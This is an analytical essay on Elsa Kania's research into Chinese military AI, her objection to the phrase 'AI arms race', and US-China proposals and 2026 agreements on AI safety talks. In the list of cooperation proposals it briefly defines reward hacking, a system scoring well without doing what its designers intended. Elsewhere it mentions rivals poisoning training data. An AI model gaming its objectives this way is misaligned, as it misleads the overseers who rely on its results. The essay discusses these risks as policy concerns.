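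Large language models add another risk, because their errors are hard to notice without careful checking. Each side also has a reason to corrupt the other's training data or exploit flaws in its models. Kania advised NATO to keep testing and validation a priority as it speeds up its own experiments with AI, and to protect its command networks against jamming and cyberattack. She also recommended closer partnerships with leading technology companies. Microsoft, which stands to benefit from that advice, helped fund the research.

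Other analysts are less impressed with PLA command. In *Peace Disease*, Byman (2026) lists the PLA's likely weaknesses in wartime, including joint warfighting and mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and subordinates choose how to reach it. In *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*, Wirth (2025) argues that the demand for loyalty to the Party permeates the PLA's culture. Kania accepts some of this. She told Minnich that for strategic decisions "the buck stops with Xi Jinping", and that this could become a bottleneck in a crisis with several fronts. She claims that the PLA can change how it commands, which is compatible with Byman's doubts about how well it would fight.

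The purges are a bigger difficulty for her. In October 2026 the Party's Central Committee ratified the expulsion of 16 senior officers, and Morris, M’Ba and Ho (2026) report concern in *PLA Watch #27* about the effect of the upheaval on readiness. Exercises may teach officers initiative, but officers who have watched that many superiors disappear have good reason to wait for orders.

### How much AI has reached the troops?

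Journal articles and patents, which supplied much of Kania's evidence in 2017, are evidence of research and little more. A request for bids shows that the PLA wants to buy something. An exercise that includes a system shows that the system exists and that a unit has tried it. Only routine use by ordinary units shows that the PLA has fielded it. Many claims about "Chinese military AI" rest on research papers or requests for bids.

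Kania's 2017 expectations about drones have held up best. She told Minnich that the PLA's ability to mass-produce unmanned systems and begin putting them into operation was significant, and that in this area "the balance may be tilting in China's favor". The number of drones does not show how much they can do without a pilot, however, and the swarms she described in 2017 require drones to coordinate among themselves. She also expected intelligence processing to be an early use, and in the same interview she named it among the practical near-term applications. Chinese companies now advertise satellites that analyse images in orbit instead of sending everything to the ground first.

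The evidence on software for commanders has improved since 2017, and research is plentiful, but the main question remains unsettled. When ChatGPT arrived, PLA academics saw that China was behind the leading models, and they were soon writing about military language models and teams of AI agents that would share the work of a command post. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, the war-gaming expert, suggested using ChatGPT-like systems for data analysis and decision support.

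Researchers also now have much better evidence of what the PLA wants to buy. In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, concentrating on AI for command, surveillance and targeting. However, a request describes something the buyer does not yet have. In *China’s AI Arsenal*, a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, the same researchers described a rapid push to bring AI into China's military modernization.

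The National University of Defense Technology, where Liu Zhong's team built its "external brain", has also developed War Skull, a series of programs for war-gaming contests. In 2020 the university reported a win for the second version. Kania writes that the PLA has reportedly begun moving such systems into operational use, but her main source for War Skull is the university's own article, and she adds that PLA experts know how much messier a real battlefield is than a war game. At the 2024 Zhuhai airshow, CETC displayed a command system that, according to Chinese reports, gives commanders intelligent assistance. Companies use airshows to sell their products, so the display is weak evidence of who uses the system.

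The use of AI she considered most distinctive in 2017 therefore remains unproven in the field, although the subtitle of Meia Nouwens's chapter for NBR describes a move "from Weapons Applications toward a Battle Brain". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) identifies integration as the key to the PLA's goals. A command program is of limited use if it cannot draw on sensors and databases across the services.

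The PLA's public statements do not support her suggestion that it might be more willing to take people out of the loop. Its newspaper still insists on human authority, and a 2025 article that Lim cites argued that only a human can bear responsibility for war. In her 2025 paper, Kania describes the PLA's approach as pragmatic. She writes that its writers looked for the most effective combination of human and machine, and did not treat traditional forms of human control as an absolute requirement. Newspaper articles cannot show what a ship's crew would do with a hundred drones approaching, and the settings of the ship's defences are not public.

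Kania acknowledges that the boldest expectation, that China might overtake the United States in AI, had not come true when ChatGPT appeared five years later. She considers the later success of the Chinese company DeepSeek a major milestone, particularly for building more efficient systems. Even if the two countries' best models were equally capable, that would not show how well either military could use them. When Minnich asked about the PLA's technology in general, Kania said there was hype "but also real progress", and that the balance varied by technology.

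## Why does she reject the phrase "AI arms race", and what does she propose instead?

Kania set out her objections in April 2018 in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, an article for Defense One. That month Google employees had urged the company to leave Project Maven, and in March leading AI researchers had called for a boycott of a Korean university over its work with a defence company. Kania agreed that the United States, China and Russia were competing to put AI into their forces, but she objected to calling the whole competition an arms race. By January 2020 she was "absolutely exhausted" by such talk, she told Gady in *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, an interview for The Diplomat.

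### What the phrase leaves out

Kania rejects the phrase mainly because AI is not a weapon. Rivals in an arms race build weapons they can count, such as battleships or missiles. "AI" is a loose name for many techniques, and the military uses she listed in 2018 included analysing video, defending networks and predicting when equipment will need repair. Maintenance software can matter a great deal to an air force without being a weapon.

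She also thought that some of the largest effects on security might begin in civilian life. Automation could put enough people out of work to destabilize a country, and uneven gains could widen the gap between rich and poor nations. She told Gady that economic strength is the foundation of the long-term rivalry, and that talk of an arms race distracts from it. A government that believes it is in an arms race buys weapons, but Kania wanted money for basic research, better schools and a welcome for foreign scientists. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in August 2019, she said that talent would determine who had the advantage, and hoped that the US Department of Education would think harder about AI, as the Pentagon already had.

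Her remaining reason was that American and Chinese researchers worked together. In 2018, for example, MIT announced partnerships with the Chinese companies iFlytek and SenseTime. Kania thought this openness helped American science and let each country see some of the other's research. But she wanted limits, and criticised papers on target recognition that a Google researcher had written with a Chinese colleague. This is her weakest argument against the term "arms race", because Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before 1914 while they raced to build battleships.

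### Who is "who", and what is "winning"?

Kania said on the podcast that people used to ask her often who was winning the AI race, and that she often answered with questions of her own. She asked whether "who" meant American and Chinese companies or the two countries as wholes, given that their researchers depend on each other. She also asked whether "winning" meant being first to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, or making the best use of AI across the economy. A country could build the most capable system first and still fail to make good use of AI if few of its firms adopted it.

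She similarly told Gady that the US military might come to lead in cyber operations and China's in hypersonic weapons that operate autonomously, while Russia's might have the most experience with unmanned vehicles in cities. She offered these as possibilities because outsiders cannot count or measure a military's software.

Her fellow guest Helen Toner attributed some of the American alarm to timing. US defence planners had recently shifted their main focus from terrorism to China and Russia, so news of Chinese progress reached people who were already looking for it. The two governments were reacting to each other by issuing policy papers. She thought the American demand for a strategy to match Beijing's, which she had found farcical, had died down once President Trump launched the American AI Initiative in 2019.

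Toner also argued against the common claim that China would win because its larger population and weaker privacy rules give it more data. Tencent reportedly struggled to share data between its own departments. American companies have customers worldwide, so they often have as many users as Chinese ones. Some systems need no collected data. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games and became stronger than the original. Toner also shared Kania's 2017 view that data is useful mainly for the task it comes from. Kania called the saying that data is the new oil "at best a massive oversimplification".

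Kania and Toner were both worried about China. Kania described facial recognition aimed at ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, where by some estimates the government had imprisoned more than a million Uyghurs. After a visit to Beijing, she compared surveillance to air pollution because it is everywhere and ordinary citizens can do little about it. She welcomed the Beijing AI Principles, an ethics statement launched with some involvement from China's science ministry, but saw no way to enforce them and doubted they would restrain the government. She also worried that Chinese companies would export increasingly autonomous drones to armies that might use them to violate human rights. Toner called China's use of AI for domestic control "extremely concerning".

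### Her own warnings about arms racing

The best argument against Kania comes from her own work. In 2017 she had warned of "destabilizing arms race dynamics". She later wrote in a Hoover Institution essay that the United States and China were in a severe security dilemma, in which a state arms for its own safety, its rival feels less safe and arms in turn, and both end up worse off.

AI can deepen the dilemma because much of it is invisible. A satellite can photograph a new missile base, but two drones that look identical may run very different software. An army that cannot tell which software it faces will tend to assume the better version and spend accordingly. Its rival then has to guess what that spending produced, and does the same. Kania thought a "new round of arms racing" could follow. A critic can fairly ask why she still wants people to stop using the term.

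In the same essay, Kania calls the idea of an AI arms race "inadequate and incomplete", which is milder than calling it false. She can think that arms racing may break out in parts of the rivalry and still reject the phrase as a description of the whole. Two of her co-authors on an earlier CNAS report have defended versions of this position.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in *The Algorithms of August* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that there would be "many AI arms races", as countries and some armed groups developed algorithms for particular tasks. On this view, two navies could race to build drone swarms while hospitals in both countries used the same software to read X-rays. He pointed out that private investors in North America invested $15 billion to $23 billion in AI in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programmes. But Horowitz kept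 the term that Kania wants to drop, and opened his article by announcing that an AI arms race was coming.

Paul Scharre tested the term against military spending, which should grow unusually fast in an arms race. In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he concluded that the competition in military AI did not fit the traditional definition. Spending figures from the time support his conclusion. Gady put the Pentagon's research spending on AI and machine learning at almost $1 billion for the 2020 fiscal year, about a seventh of 1% of its roughly $700 billion budget. That figure leaves out AI inside other programmes, but even if the true total were 70 times higher, AI would make up only about a tenth of the budget.

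Scharre still thought the competition was dangerous. Commanders who believe they are in a race, even if they aren't, may cut corners on testing to field a system before their rivals do, and the system may then attack something it shouldn't. Kania and Scharre are right that the competition didn't meet the definition of an arms race, at least given the budgets of that period, but that doesn't remove the danger she described in 2017.

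### How the argument stands in 2026

American officials have not taken her advice. "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says in a clip that opens the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026). Its host, Ryan Hass, says the Trump administration often uses the idea of a race to explain why it wants to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies. Kania's complaint that the phrase distracts people from economics is now dated, because officials use it to argue for economic policies. Her point about talent has held up better. R. David Edelman of MIT, a guest on the podcast, expects the United States to stay ahead in innovation largely because the world's best researchers want to work there, but warns that the country could squander this advantage.

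Her question about what "winning" means has held up best. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner, by then CSET's interim executive director, described how Washington kept changing its reasons for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Officials first cited weapons and human rights abuses, although drones and facial recognition do not need the huge chips used in data centres. Later they said the aim was to stop China from building the most advanced AI. Then David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as having a larger share of the chip market, so selling an advanced chip to a Chinese laboratory, a loss under the previous definition, would count as a win.

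Kyle Chan of Brookings doubts that the United States and China have the same goal. American laboratories are trying to build artificial general intelligence, while the Chinese government mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and public services. He expects the United States to lead in software and China in robots.

The ties between the two research systems have weakened and changed. Chan thinks the export controls have slowed Chinese laboratories' training of large models and pushed China to build its own chip industry. Yet American developers like Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Edelman said some American companies use them because they cost 5% as much as American ones. Chinese programmers like Anthropic's Claude, though Anthropic has begun to tighten access. Using each other's products is a weaker tie than the joint research Kania had in mind.

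AI as a whole is still not a weapon, but this is now a weaker argument against the phrase "arms race" than it was. In 2018 Kania said that AI was too "brittle" for fully autonomous weapons to be close. By 2026 Chan worried that China might be first to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos and test it on American cyber defences. The same model that helps a company write software can help an attacker break into it, so a lead in general-purpose AI can become a military lead with little extra work. Scharre has also become more urgent. According to CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), he argues that we are "hurtling toward" the battlefield singularity.

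Commentators disagree about how much talk of a race matters. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that it is changing how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries see the relationship. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington that anything with the word "China" attached gets done. Edelman thinks that in the United States the race is mostly a justification people add afterwards to policies they already wanted. If he is right, they would find another justification without the phrase, and Kania's argument against it matters less than her practical proposals.

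### Locks, tests and fail-safes

Those proposals start from the interest that the United States, China and Russia share in avoiding an unintended war. In the Defense One article, Kania suggested that major militaries commit to standards for testing AI systems and build in fail-safes or "circuit breakers", so that people could stay in control of a system that went wrong. A military could do both by itself, without having to trust the others.

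She cited the permissive action link as a precedent for going further. The United States developed this coded lock during the Cold War to stop anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without authorization. It then offered the technology to others, since an unauthorized launch by any country would endanger everyone. The comparison fits the motive well but the technology less well, because a lock doesn't improve a missile's range or accuracy, while a good method for testing an AI system helps its makers build a better weapon by showing them what to fix.

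Kania took up this problem with Andrew Imbrie, a colleague at CSET, in their 2019 policy brief *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*. One of their examples was Poseidon, a self-navigating, nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027. Imbrie and Kania feared militaries would rush out systems that were "unsafe, untested, or unreliable", and enemies would corrupt the data or exploit flaws in the algorithms.

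They proposed to build up cooperation gradually, as they explained in a shorter article that CSET also published:

- Governments would agree on definitions and be more open about how they design and use military AI.
- Researchers would work together on subjects such as how to check that a self-driving vehicle is safe.
- Outside experts would hold talks, some with officials present and some without, on specific technical problems. One is "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.
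- Armed forces would later discuss testing with each other, and diplomats would add AI to existing talks on cyber security and nuclear weapons.
- If all this went well, governments would decide which safety research to share, such as designs for fail-safes or for algorithms that supervise other systems.

Imbrie and Kania wanted regular reviews of whether the talks were achieving anything, and precautions against spying and the loss of technology. They also wanted American participants to raise China's use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs. No office in the US government seemed to track all the unofficial dialogues, so officials might never hear what the experts had learned.

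They acknowledged the main drawback, which is that a rival can deploy a more reliable system sooner and use it more. Suppose a navy's software mistakes a civilian ship for a warship once in 1,000 encounters, and the navy trusts it with only 1,000 encounters a year. The software makes about one such mistake a year. Shared testing methods then cut the error rate to one in 5,000, and the navy becomes confident enough to use the software in 20,000 encounters a year. It now makes about four mistakes a year, although it is a fifth as likely to err in each encounter, and the navy is also more formidable.

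Whether sharing is wise therefore depends on what the rival would do without help. If it would deploy the unreliable system anyway, the help prevents accidents with little downside, but if it would wait until the system worked, the help lets it deploy the weapon sooner. Imbrie and Kania left how much different countries care about reliability to later research, which is a serious gap because their case depends on it. Kania's work on the PLA offers evidence for both answers, since PLA writers are enthusiastic about AI but PLA commanders dislike delegating. Fail-safes look like a better thing to share first than testing methods, because an off switch does less to improve a weapon.

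The case for talking has become stronger. In 2026, Edelman worried about a crisis in which a plane goes down or an air-defence system with some AI in it fires, and nobody can explain why. Each side already suspects the other of fielding error-prone systems, and neither would have much time. He wants the two governments to have the kind of hard conversations that Washington and Moscow had for decades.

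### What governments have agreed since

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But when Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, AI "attracted little attention", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that by September the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI, within their regular trade talks. The same month Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

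In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each country would use the channel to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is close to what Imbrie and Kania proposed seven years earlier, but they wanted the talks to include the armed forces eventually, whereas this dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, so it may do less than Bessent's description suggests.

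After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed on a broader principle, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "Involved" is vague enough to cover either a human in the loop or one who is only on it. Imbrie and Kania wanted to start with shared definitions to avoid this kind of ambiguity. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the relationship.

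Kania never expected much from a ban on autonomous weapons. Twenty-six countries wanted one when she wrote in 2018, but she doubted that governments could agree on what to ban or check that others were complying. She also pointed out that the Islamic State was already using cheap commercial drones. Above all, she thought it unlikely that any major military would "tie its hands". A UN group on cyber security had made real progress before the great powers fell out, and she expected the group on autonomous weapons to struggle in the same way.

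On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on possible rules, without deciding whether they would be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Kania was right to doubt the major militaries. The outcome is weaker evidence for her other doubts, because the conference works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement however clear its definitions are. She was arguably too gloomy in 2018 when she wrote that this "Pandora's box" was in many respects already open. Eight years later, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cited activists who say that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts, but reported that they had not been widely rolled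 out.
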